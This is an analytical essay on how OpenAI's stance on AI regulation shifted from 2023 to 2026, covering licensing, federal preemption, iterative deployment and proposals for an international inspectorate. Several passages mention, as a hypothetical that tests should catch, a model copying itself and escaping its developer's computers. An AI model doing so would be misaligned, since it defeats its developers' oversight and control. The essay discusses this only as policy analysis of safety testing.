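# OpenAI on AI regulation: licensing in 2023, federal preemption in 2025, mandatory rules in 2026

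## OpenAI, the regulatory terms and iterative deployment

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. These large language models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions and write prose and code. Since 2023 the company has been prominent in the American debate over AI law. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate in May 2023 to consider licensing powerful models. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. By September 2026 it wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules, but did not want a regulator to be able to block a release.

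### The company in early 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and OpenAI (2019) announced a hybrid it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a ceiling agreed in advance, which was 100 times their stake for the first investors. Returns above the ceiling would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

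In 2019 OpenAI had about 100 staff and planned to concentrate on technology, leaving commercial products for later. By March 2023 it had released ChatGPT (in November 2022), added a paid subscription, and released GPT-4, its strongest model at the time. Other firms could build its models into their own software through an API, an interface that sends requests to OpenAI's servers and returns the answers. In January 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar" investment from Microsoft, which had already invested in 2019 and 2021. Microsoft did not disclose the sum, according to DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023). OpenAI continued to run its research and products only on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

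Altman (2023) offered this structure as a safeguard in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. He wrote that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control the company, and that the nonprofit alone would govern any AGI. Those were real constraints on paper. Still, returns capped at 100 times the original stake leave plenty of room for commercial ambition, and a company that runs everything on one investor's computers depends on that investor even if the investor has no board seat. OpenAI has since replaced the arrangement. Its *Our structure* describes a public benefit corporation, announced in October 2025, in which the nonprofit holds conventional equity and keeps control.

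### A ladder of rules

"Regulation" covers measures that differ widely in what they require. Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, has just trained a model, Heron, that turns out to be good at finding security holes in office software. The table lists the measures from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | What Larkfield must do | What the government can do about Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Keep its own public promises, for example to let outsiders test Heron's hacking skills | Criticize; Larkfield breaks no AI law by dropping the promise |
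| Registration | Notify a federal office that Heron exists and who built it | Penalize a failure to notify, but not object to the model |
| Disclosure | Publish Heron's test results, known weaknesses and safety plan | Penalize omissions and false statements |
| Mandatory evaluation | Hand Heron to government testers | Learn what Heron can do; the statute decides whether a bad result stops the release |
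| Licensing | Obtain permission to build or release models of Heron's class, and keep to the conditions | Refuse, suspend or withdraw the permission |
| Pre-release approval | Wait for a decision on Heron itself | Stop Heron from going on sale |

Real laws combine these measures. A licensing system would almost certainly require testing and disclosure, and in 2023 Altman proposed "licensing or registration", which are very different measures. The last two rows differ in the way a pilot's license differs from clearance for a particular takeoff, and a pilot needs both. Larkfield could hold a valid license and still fail to get Heron approved.

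American regulators already hold powers at the upper end of this range in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses power plants and keeps two inspectors at every commercial one, and the Food and Drug Administration evaluates new drugs. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, cite both agencies as examples of expertise that individual states would struggle to assemble. They also note the common complaint that a single national regulator can become a bottleneck and slow innovation more than safety warrants. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September 2026 that Senate negotiators wanted to give the federal government this kind of power over AI, allowing it to block unsafe models, and to impose a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions) on AI companies.

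Much of the later argument concerns mandatory evaluation, because the term can mean a test that only reports on a model or one that can block its release. The likely tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that assesses the national security risks of AI models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. If Congress only required Larkfield to submit Heron to CAISI for testing, Larkfield could release the model the day after reading an alarming report.

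A law also has to settle whom it covers. Most proposals for strict rules apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so they need a capability threshold, the level of ability above which the rules apply. If the threshold is just below Heron's level, Larkfield has to comply but a start-up with a weaker model does not. If it is much lower, the start-up also has to pay for lawyers and testers, and Larkfield may not mind a competitor having that expense.

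### Preemption, and what a moratorium leaves out

Congress had passed no law creating broad regulatory powers over AI by June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). States had begun to write their own AI laws. A company that dislikes those laws can fight them one at a time or ask the federal government to override them all.

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The basis is the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes its forms. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. In implied preemption, courts infer the displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose. They may find that federal rules are so pervasive that they leave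 no room for state law, as in nuclear safety (field preemption), or that a state law conflicts with a federal one (conflict preemption). For example, if a state ordered Larkfield to publish all of Heron's hacking tests while a federal statute required it to keep them secret, Larkfield could not obey both, and the state rule would give way. A state law can also be preempted because it obstructs Congress's aims. Congress's purpose decides every case. Judges sometimes start by presuming that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers over health and safety, but the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

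A president cannot preempt state law alone. As an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains, Congress must act or must have authorized someone else to act, so an agency can preempt state law by regulation only if Congress gave it that power. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, applies this to the order on state AI laws that President Trump signed in December 2025. The order could tell federal officials to sue states or withhold grants from them, but it could not cancel any state statute. Bullock also warns that advocates of preemption had started calling it a "federal framework" because the public likes the idea of national AI rules much more than the idea of stopping states from making their own.

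The effect of preemption depends on what, if anything, Congress puts in place of the state rules. A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. It can also be much weaker than the rules it displaces. When Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress barred such state rules and substituted what Fu and Phillips-Robins call a far weaker federal standard. In their survey of past technologies, Congress usually replaced the state rules it preempted with some federal standard.

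A moratorium temporarily bans states from passing or enforcing AI laws. The version that Congress debated in 2025 would have stopped most state AI laws for five or ten years without setting federal standards. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, from the Center for American Progress, explains that ordinary preemption replaces a state rule with a federal one, while a moratorium suspends the states' authority without requiring a federal rule. The Center opposed the measure, so it had reason to stress this difference. A bill with a time limit may be either kind. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, described a bipartisan House proposal that would override state AI laws for three years and also write existing federal AI programs into law. Under the 2025 moratorium, almost no AI-specific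 law would have applied to Larkfield.

Lawyers disagree over whether Congress may pass a moratorium on state AI laws without a federal scheme to replace them. They differ over how to read *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting. The Court reasoned that Congress may regulate private actors but may not give orders to state legislatures, and that valid preemption always rests on a federal law that regulates private actors. Fu and Phillips-Robins take this to mean that Congress needs a federal scheme before it can preempt state law in a field. An analysis in Just Security calls the proposed moratorium a plainly unconstitutional command to the states, because its text did not regulate private conduct. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, disputes that *Murphy* requires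 a federal scheme, but grants that history, and perhaps prudence, favors having one.

Airline deregulation is the difficult precedent for both camps. In 1978 Congress cut back its own rules on airlines and barred states from regulating their rates, routes and services, much like a moratorium with no end date. The Supreme Court let that ban stand by reading the statute as giving airlines a federal right to set those terms themselves. By the same reasoning, drafters might save an AI moratorium by giving developers an explicit right to build and sell models, though few members of Congress would want to defend that provision.

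### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's theory of how to make AI safe affects which rules the company could comfortably accept. Under this theory, called iterative deployment, OpenAI releases successively stronger models so that the company and society can learn from real use. In 2019, by contrast, it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious uses, a choice it revisits in *How we think about safety and alignment*. By early 2023 gradual release was established policy, and three texts from that year explain it: OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February), its *Our approach to AI safety* (April), and the safety section of Altman's testimony (May).

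Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting it, and had outside experts try to make it produce disinformation or information about weapons. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, made a preliminary check of whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. OpenAI releases a model to a limited group first and widens the group step by step. The model stays on the company's servers, and customers receive its answers but not its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This lets OpenAI watch for abuse and cut off abusers. Altman said that keeping the weights in house also protects the company's intellectual property. OpenAI uses what its staff observe to adjust the model's training, the usage policies and the software that detects violations. Gradual release also gives people outside the company time to get used to the technology,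 and legislators time to "put regulation in place".

The argument for iterative deployment is that laboratories are poor at predicting misuse, and OpenAI had some evidence for this. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what happened after the company opened GPT-3 to a small group of outside developers in 2020. Staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but they ended up stopping hundreds of actors with a much wider range of aims, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. They had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers because they expected propagandists to write articles. A pilot study found that the limit had little effect on violations, and staff came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the bigger danger.

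This evidence is decent, though self-reported, but it covers only a particular kind of harm. Spam is frequent and fairly easy to spot, and the first response to it doesn't have to be right. The underlying premise, set out in the February essay, is that deploying weaker systems first reduces the number of "one shot to get it right" situations and lets society make its choices "while the stakes are relatively low". This holds only if people can notice and survive the failures of today's model, and can apply the lessons to the next model before it arrives. Larkfield can close the accounts and retrain Heron if it writes spam, but if Heron helps a customer shut down a hospital network, closing the account afterwards won't undo the harm to patients.

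In the same essay, OpenAI wrote that the balance of benefit and harm "could shift", for instance if deployment empowered malicious actors or sped up an unsafe race, and that it would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. It did not name a measurement that would show when this had happened. Learning by release would work worst with an AI capable enough to accelerate its own progress, a situation the essay also describes. OpenAI expected the final stages of such a transition to go quickly.

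*Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, on the Alignment Forum, reproduces a further passage saying that many at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon but develop slowly from there. They reasoned that an early start leaves less of a "compute overhang", a stock of spare computing power that a later breakthrough could exploit all at once. The argument is coherent, but it also gives a company already building AGI a reason not to wait.

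None of this committed OpenAI to opposing regulation. In its February essay, OpenAI called for independent audits before new releases and for major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale. In the April text, it said regulation was needed to make rigorous safety testing general practice. Iterative deployment is harder to reconcile with pre-release approval, because a regulator who stops Heron also stops Larkfield from learning from Heron's users. An official who believes in iterative deployment will see that as harmful to safety, while one who doubts that the early failures will be small will see stopping such releases as the purpose of the approval power.

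Iterative deployment also benefited OpenAI commercially. When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in January 2023, it gave learning from real-world use as a reason for selling its models through Azure. A year earlier, it had noted that developers overwhelmingly preferred the models it had trained to follow users' intentions, work that began as safety research. It had also conceded that safety and profit would not always align this well. As long as they do, it is hard to tell from the company's conduct which one it puts first.

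Requests for regulation are no easier to interpret. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that carmakers opposed California's first emissions limits in the 1960s, then called for national standards once New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits of their own. The carmakers could do this without changing their view of smog. OpenAI went from supporting licensing in 2023 to federal preemption in 2025 to mandatory rules in 2026. Its threat model, meaning its account of what could go wrong with AI, how, and at what point, may have changed. Or its view of the danger may have stayed much the same while its investors, its competitors and the legislatures it faced changed.

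## The May 2023 Senate testimony and the licensing proposal

Altman testified under oath on May 16, 2023, to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He appeared with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for doubting the AI industry's claims. Many of the senators thought Congress had acted far too late on social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023).

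Altman made his proposal in writing and then aloud, and the spoken version went a good deal further. (OpenAI's website dates the written testimony June 22, 2023, but that is the date of his later answers to senators' follow-up questions.)

### From "consider" to a new agency

In the written testimony, Altman asked the government to "consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. He wanted AI companies to test their models before release, internally and with outsiders, and to publish the results. He suggested that a broad range of experts and organizations write the safety standards and keep updating them, because the technology changes quickly. He also asked policymakers to work out how licensing could operate globally, perhaps with some intergovernmental oversight. He did not propose a new agency in this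 document or explain what would happen to a model that did badly in its tests. Because registration only means notifying the government, Congress could have adopted much of this advice without giving the government the power to block a model's release.

*Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing, shows that Altman's wording grew firmer as the morning went on. In his opening statement, he had already changed "licensing or registration" to "licensing and testing". Lindsey Graham then compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license, and asked whether OpenAI's tools should need one too. Altman said yes and added that OpenAI would be enthusiastic about a new agency. When Graham suggested that the agency should be able to take a license away, Altman replied, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do."

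Graham was leading the witness, so those answers might only show that Altman was being agreeable. The exchange with John Kennedy is better evidence. Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day", and Altman had three ready:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, make sure that developers complied with safety standards, and withdraw licenses where necessary.
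2. The standards would include "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed". His example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
3. Independent experts, separate from both the company and the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

This combines licensing with pre-release approval. Under the written version, Larkfield, the hypothetical company from the previous section, might have had to do little more than register Heron and publish its test results. Under the version Altman gave Kennedy, Larkfield couldn't release Heron if it failed its tests, and could lose the right to build a successor.

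At one point Altman seemed to want a check even earlier than release. Josh Hawley asked about an open letter, signed by Marcus, calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman thought a fixed-length pause was the wrong approach because nobody had said what should happen when it ended. He said the important things were audits, adversarial testing and safety standards that a model must pass "before training". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, so his answer did not affect the company's plans at the time.

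Five weeks later, the proposal had softened a little. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) told senators that OpenAI supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. Although this was firmer than the earlier "consider", his answers on regulation left out the new agency and the power to revoke a license, and replaced the tests with risk assessments that licensees "could be" required to perform.

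| | Written testimony, May 16 | Spoken answers, May 16 | Written answers, June 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government control | Consider licensing or registration | License from a new agency, which can revoke it | Registration, disclosure and licensing |
| Tests before release | Internal and external, with published results | Specific tests that the model must pass | Risk assessments, with no list of passing scores |
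| Models covered | Those above a capability threshold | Those above a capability threshold, but not the models of 2023 | Future models more capable than those already shown to be safe |

Kennedy had followed up by asking for a list of the tests a model must pass before deployment. Altman instead sent a description of OpenAI's internal process. A safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, while models similar to those already on sale went through lighter checks. The company sometimes set a numerical target, such as the share of harmful requests a model should refuse, and at other times relied on staff to judge whether their understanding of the risks had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. Altman also enclosed the GPT-4 system card, which describes the model's risks and how OpenAI tested for them.

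The answer was probably honest, since OpenAI and its competitors were still developing standardized tests for dangerous capabilities, as Altman told Kennedy. But without those tests, the spoken proposal was seriously incomplete. An agency would have trouble defending in court a decision to refuse a license because a company's understanding had failed to converge. It would need a test and a passing mark, and in June 2023 OpenAI could not supply them, though it had proposed such tests.

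### Which models, and which dangers

Senator Mazie Hirono had trouble imagining a licensing system that could cover something as vast as AI. She pointed out that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without licensing anyone. Altman agreed. He said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today", which excluded the products OpenAI then sold. He wanted it for when AI came closer to artificial general intelligence, which he thought might take a long time.

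Jon Ossoff asked Altman to define the threshold above which a model would need a license, and Altman offered two ways to set it. The easier is to require a license for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Regulators would have to keep adjusting that amount, and Altman thought it might have to come down as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, which he considered harder but more accurate. Pressed for examples, he named a model that could help create novel biological agents and one that could "persuade, manipulate, influence" what a person does or believes.

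Altman's biological example is fairly clear, but his persuasion example is hard to reconcile with his answer to Hirono. Earlier in the hearing, he had told Hawley that the models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election coming the next year. Marcus cited early research in which opinionated language models had changed users' views. If persuasion was the threshold, GPT-4 may already have crossed it. Altman was improvising and had asked to reply later in writing, so it would be unfair to treat his examples as a worked-out position. Still, they show how easily a capability threshold can cover products that its author meant to exclude.

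Altman's written testimony does not make clear which dangers would justify a license. He discussed false answers, hateful content, disinformation, information about weapons, privacy, harm to children, cyberattacks and lost jobs. He also mentioned that OpenAI was developing tests for capabilities that could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security". He did not include human extinction or the loss of human control over AI among the risks. The closest he came was mentioning that the Alignment Research Center had checked GPT-4 for autonomous actions.

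Altman was only slightly more explicit in person. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted an earlier statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus objected that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. In the Digital Watch transcript, Altman answers that his worst fear is that the industry causes "significant harm to the world", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He did not say how, and the only concrete mechanism he gave for losing control of an AI was the self-copying model in his answer to Kennedy, who had just asked the witnesses to assume that someone might use AI "to kill all of us".

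Most of the harms in the written testimony were already covered by some law or regulator, and a license to train frontier models would be poorly suited to problems such as a chatbot inventing a polling station. The case for licensing rested on future systems and on dangers that Altman mostly did not describe. He may have thought that talk of extinction would sound absurd at the hearing. OpenAI discussed such dangers more readily in an essay on governing superintelligence that it published the following week.

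### How a licensing system would work

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek et al., 2023), published in July 2023, gave the fullest account of what licensing might involve. Its two dozen authors included several OpenAI employees and people from universities, think tanks and competing laboratories. OpenAI put the paper on its website, but it was not a statement of company policy.

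"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Once a model is in use, its developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it. The capabilities also spread, because others can steal a model, copy it or reproduce it more cheaply than the original developer did. Punishing a company after harm occurs would therefore often be too late.

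"Frontier AI Regulation" therefore proposes three building blocks. The first is a process for setting safety standards, with experts from inside and outside the industry. The second is government visibility into who is building what, through registration, regular reports and whistleblower protection. The third is a way to make companies comply, with options ranging from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority that can investigate and fine, to licensing.

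Suppose Larkfield wants to train a much larger successor to Heron. It first estimates how much computing power the training will take. The paper's suggested threshold, meant as a simple starting point, is 10^26 arithmetic operations, which is several times what GPT-4 needed by most outside estimates. If the new model will exceed that, Larkfield registers it and reports on its plans. It assesses what the model might be able to do and how well people could control it, and it brings in outside experts to check. The results determine whether and how Larkfield releases the model. A model with no serious dangers can go on sale, a riskier one needs safeguards or a restricted group of customers, and one whose severe risks Larkfield cannot reduce should not be released. After release, Larkfield keeps monitoring the model and repeats the assessment when it learns something new or changes the model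 substantially.

Without a license requirement, all this depends on Larkfield's good faith or on penalties afterwards, whereas a license would require Larkfield to show that it met the standards before it could proceed. The paper distinguished a license to deploy a model from a license to develop it. A deployment license resembles the approval of a new drug. A development license intrudes much further into a company's research, but it is the only kind that helps if the danger arises before release, for instance if thieves take the weights or if the model can copy itself off Larkfield's servers, as in Altman's example. The paper argued that licensing was warranted only for the riskiest activities and would probably be excessive for the systems of 2023, as Altman had also told Hirono.

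OpenAI's case for iterative deployment also rested on the unpredictability of new models. At the hearing, Altman told Chris Coons that building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well. Anderljung and colleagues started from the same unpredictability and concluded that developers must do more before release. Both conclusions can be right, but a regulator has to decide which uncertainty is tolerable in a live product, and neither the paper nor the testimony provided tests for deciding that.

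### The charge that licensing protects incumbents

Peter Welch, who favored a new agency, asked the witnesses what could go wrong with one. Altman's first worry was that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". In his written testimony he had put it more mildly, saying that OpenAI was committed to working with policymakers to maintain US leadership in AI and to making the benefits available to as many Americans as possible. In 2023 he treated a slowdown as a risk to manage while regulating. When he next testified to Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow America's AI efforts (Fortune, 2025).

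His second worry was that rules might impose a burden "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". Marcus then called the general problem regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the regulation meant to restrain it. He described a system in which government appears to act but achieves nothing except to "keep out the little players", because only big firms can afford to comply.

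Hawley objected to the agency itself because he thought government agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they supervise. He preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more and would leave gaps. Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue, then agreed that clearer laws would be good. In his June answers, he said AI developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users should share responsibility. He also warned that overly strict liability would lead companies to restrict what their products could do.

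Blumenthal, who had spent much of his career in law enforcement, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten agencies, but without money and scientists "you guys will run circles around them". He also warned that rules can help big companies get bigger. An exchange between Kennedy and Altman illustrates the difficulty of finding qualified regulators. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send recommendations of people who could do it.

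Some of OpenAI's competitors had more direct reasons to object. Stability AI, which let outsiders download its models, sent the Senate a paper on the importance of open models for a transparent and competitive economy, according to beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*. Licensing is awkward for such a company because, once it has given away a model's weights, it can't promise a regulator that it will monitor users and cut off abusers, as OpenAI can. Montgomery opposed a new agency because IBM wanted existing regulators to control risky uses of AI, such as in elections, regardless of the underlying model.

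Altman answered the charge by pointing to the threshold. "The regulatory pressure should be on us," he told Welch, and on Google and the few other companies in the lead. Start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects would fall below the threshold and face lighter rules, but they would not be exempt, because a smaller model can still do great harm. He accepted that only a handful of companies could afford to train frontier models, and he saw some benefit in this because the government would have fewer companies to watch.

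This answers Marcus's point about little players quite well, provided they stay small. A start-up that uses OpenAI's models to sort invoices would never need a license. But that start-up is a customer of OpenAI, and the firms that threaten OpenAI are those approaching the frontier. They would face the full cost of licensing just as they began to compete. More of them would need a license if the computing threshold fell over time, as Altman expected it might. OpenAI would have an advantage in meeting the requirements because it had already tested GPT-4 at length before releasing it. Altman told Hawley that he wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had developed for that release, so competitors might have had to follow OpenAI's practices.

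The threshold does not address Hawley's objection. A regulator of five rich companies that all know far more than it does is probably easier to capture than a regulator of five hundred. Defenders of licensing can answer that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where few people would prefer to have no regulator. They can also point out that Altman told Kennedy he held no equity in OpenAI, and that Marcus, who was not an ally, vouched for the sincerity of Altman's fears. This is some evidence of why Altman made the proposal but little evidence of who would have gained from it, and Marcus had also warned that "missions drift" when so much money is at stake.

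### The commitments of July 2023

The first result was a set of voluntary commitments, which the White House announced on July 21, 2023, from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Altman had met the president and vice president in May, and later that month he wrote that he looked forward to working with the administration on "meaningful steps" to announce. In June he told the senators that companies could make voluntary commitments even before new laws took effect.

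The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test new models before release, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft. They also promised to let outsiders report security flaws, to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and to publish what their models could and could not do. Their remaining promises were to research AI's risks to society and to use AI on problems such as disease and climate change.

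Several parts of Altman's proposal appear here. The tests were to cover biological and chemical risks, hacking, and whether a model could copy itself, which was the example he had given Kennedy. There was also a threshold, since the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, including GPT-4. But there was no license, and no agency to withdraw one. A company had to run the tests, but no rule required it to hold back a model that did badly.

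These commitments were easy for OpenAI to make. Before the White House asked, it had already tested GPT-4 with outside experts, published a system card and shared the weights with no company except Microsoft. The commitments probably did more to change the other signatories' practices than OpenAI's, which has some value if one company is tempted to skip testing to beat another to market. The seven companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

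## The May 2023 essay on governing superintelligence

Six days after the hearing, on May 22, Altman and fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a short essay about a kind of danger that Altman had mostly left out of his testimony. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) defines superintelligence as future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The three founders thought that within ten years AI could conceivably outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Because AI this capable might threaten humanity's survival, they argued that society could not simply react to harm after it happened.

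The essay did not describe how such a catastrophe would happen. It compared superintelligence to nuclear energy and synthetic biology and offered three ideas for dealing with it: coordination among the leading developers, an international inspectorate, and research on how to make a superintelligence safe.

### Limiting the pace

"Governance of superintelligence" suggested two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a project that absorbed many of the existing efforts, or the developers could agree, backed by a new international organization, to limit how much the most capable systems improved each year. The essay gave no figure for the limit and did not explain how to measure it.

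In its February essay on planning for AGI, OpenAI had suggested a limit that would be easier to measure, on the growth of the computing power used to create new models. It thought the most advanced efforts might need such a limit at some point. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 arithmetic operations and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, which is ten thousand times as many. OpenAI released the two models about four years apart, so the increase averaged tenfold a year. Under a cap of threefold a year, the same increase would have taken more than eight years.

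But computing power is only an input. If developers also found methods each year that doubled what they got from the same computers, threefold growth in computing power would have the effect of sixfold growth. A cap on capability, as in the May essay, would deal with this, but only if inspectors had an agreed scale for comparing models from one year to the next. Models also improve unevenly. A successor to Heron, Larkfield's hypothetical model, might write no better than Heron but be far better at breaking into networks, and an average score would hide the change that mattered most.

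Either cap would have suited iterative deployment by leaving more time between models. OpenAI had written in February that a slower transition to very powerful AI would be easier to make safe, and that safety had to progress faster relative to capabilities. The commercial effect of a cap is harder to predict, because it would hold back the leading company but also stop a rival from leaping past it. Competitors who agreed to improve their products more slowly would probably also have to worry about antitrust law, which the essay does not mention. OpenAI returned to the subject in September 2026 in *AI policy window*, which called for shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop.

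### An inspectorate in three steps

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed systems, and set security requirements. The essay's list of powers ends with "etc." and does not mention stopping a training run.

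"Governance of superintelligence" outlines a route to this authority. Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the measures it might one day require. Individual countries could then impose the requirements, and the international agency would follow. The White House commitments of July 2023 fit the first step, and the licensing agency that Altman had described to the Senate fits the second. The essay sets no date or condition for moving from one step to the next, so a company could spend years on voluntary measures and still be following the plan.

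Suppose Larkfield trains a successor to Heron that exceeds the threshold. Inspectors might let Larkfield offer the model to 500 vetted security firms but demand better protection of the weights before a public release. This would fit iterative deployment better than a simple yes or no, because Larkfield could keep learning from the 500 firms. The essay mentions restrictions on "degrees of deployment" but doesn't make clear whether inspectors could allow no customers at all. If they could, the proposal amounted to pre-release approval by an international body.

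The agency would focus on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. The essay also called for people around the world to decide democratically on the limits and default behavior of AI systems, though OpenAI said it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

"Governance of superintelligence" gives its third idea, safety research, only two sentences, and calls it an open question on which OpenAI and others were working hard. The February essay has more of a plan, in which OpenAI would use AI to help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models, and later to come up with new safety techniques. The proposed agency would depend heavily on this research, because inspectors can test a superintelligence against a safety standard only if somebody knows what a safe one would do in the test. Otherwise, they could have full access to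 a company's computers and still be unable to tell whether a release was safe.

### The argument against stopping

"Governance of superintelligence" gave two reasons why OpenAI was building this technology. It argued that the technology would lead to a much better world, and that trying to stop it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". According to the essay, the potential gains were enormous, the cost of building a superintelligence was falling every year, and more organizations were joining in. Stopping them all would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work.

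This argument works better against a permanent ban than against a pause. It is also in some tension with the essay's own proposal, which rests on the hope that tracking computing power and energy use could make the international agency workable. If inspectors can find every project large enough to need an audit, they can also find every project large enough to prohibit. *Keep the Future Human*, which argues for closing off such development, suggests the United States could begin by asking every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop new training runs above 10^27 operations, about fifty times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. That would require close monitoring of large data centers, but not of the general public.

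The best defense of the essay's position is the falling cost of training. If a dangerous model costs a billion dollars to train today and a million in fifteen years, a ban has to reach more and more people until it resembles general surveillance. But the agency would face the same problem, because it would also have to keep lowering its threshold. The falling cost is therefore a reason to doubt that any control based on computing power will last, but it does little to favor inspection over prohibition.

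### What the essay leaves out of scope

In the section "What's not in scope", OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects should be able to develop models "below a significant capability threshold" without this kind of regulation, including "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". It wrote that the risks of 2023 systems "feel commensurate with other Internet technologies". It did not want to weaken the focus on superintelligence by applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar".

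OpenAI's essay said that the risks of existing AI needed mitigating and that society's likely approaches to them seemed appropriate, which leaves room for ordinary laws on privacy, fraud or consumer protection. Jabberwocking's *Should AI be regulated?*, a blog post from the following day, therefore went too far in concluding that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT and all its other current products "entirely unregulated", and rules only for technology about twenty years away. But the blog was right about licenses, since the essay's exemption covered everything OpenAI sold at the time. Altman had told Senator Hirono much the same. So OpenAI didn't reverse itself merely by later opposing licenses for ordinary chatbots, because it had never asked for them.

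The essay was much less clear about the models that would come next. It defined superintelligence as far beyond AGI, so if the threshold was superintelligence itself, a system that could match human experts at everything would not have needed a license. The authors probably meant a lower threshold, since the agency was to oversee "efforts" to build superintelligence and would be little use if its powers began only when one existed, but they did not say how much lower. Altman's prepared remarks to the Senate had not specified a threshold either, as The Star's *OpenAI's CEO casts global gaze in urging AI regulation in US* (2023) noted.

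Three weeks later, OpenAI set out a more demanding test in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. A developer could need a license for a model likely to be more capable than "models previously shown to be safe", the same test Altman would use in his June answers to senators. If GPT-4 counted as safe, its immediate successor might have needed a license, even if it was nowhere near superintelligence. OpenAI also suggested licensing the firms that supply computing power, which would give a regulator a second way to enforce the rules. It acknowledged that many design questions remained open.

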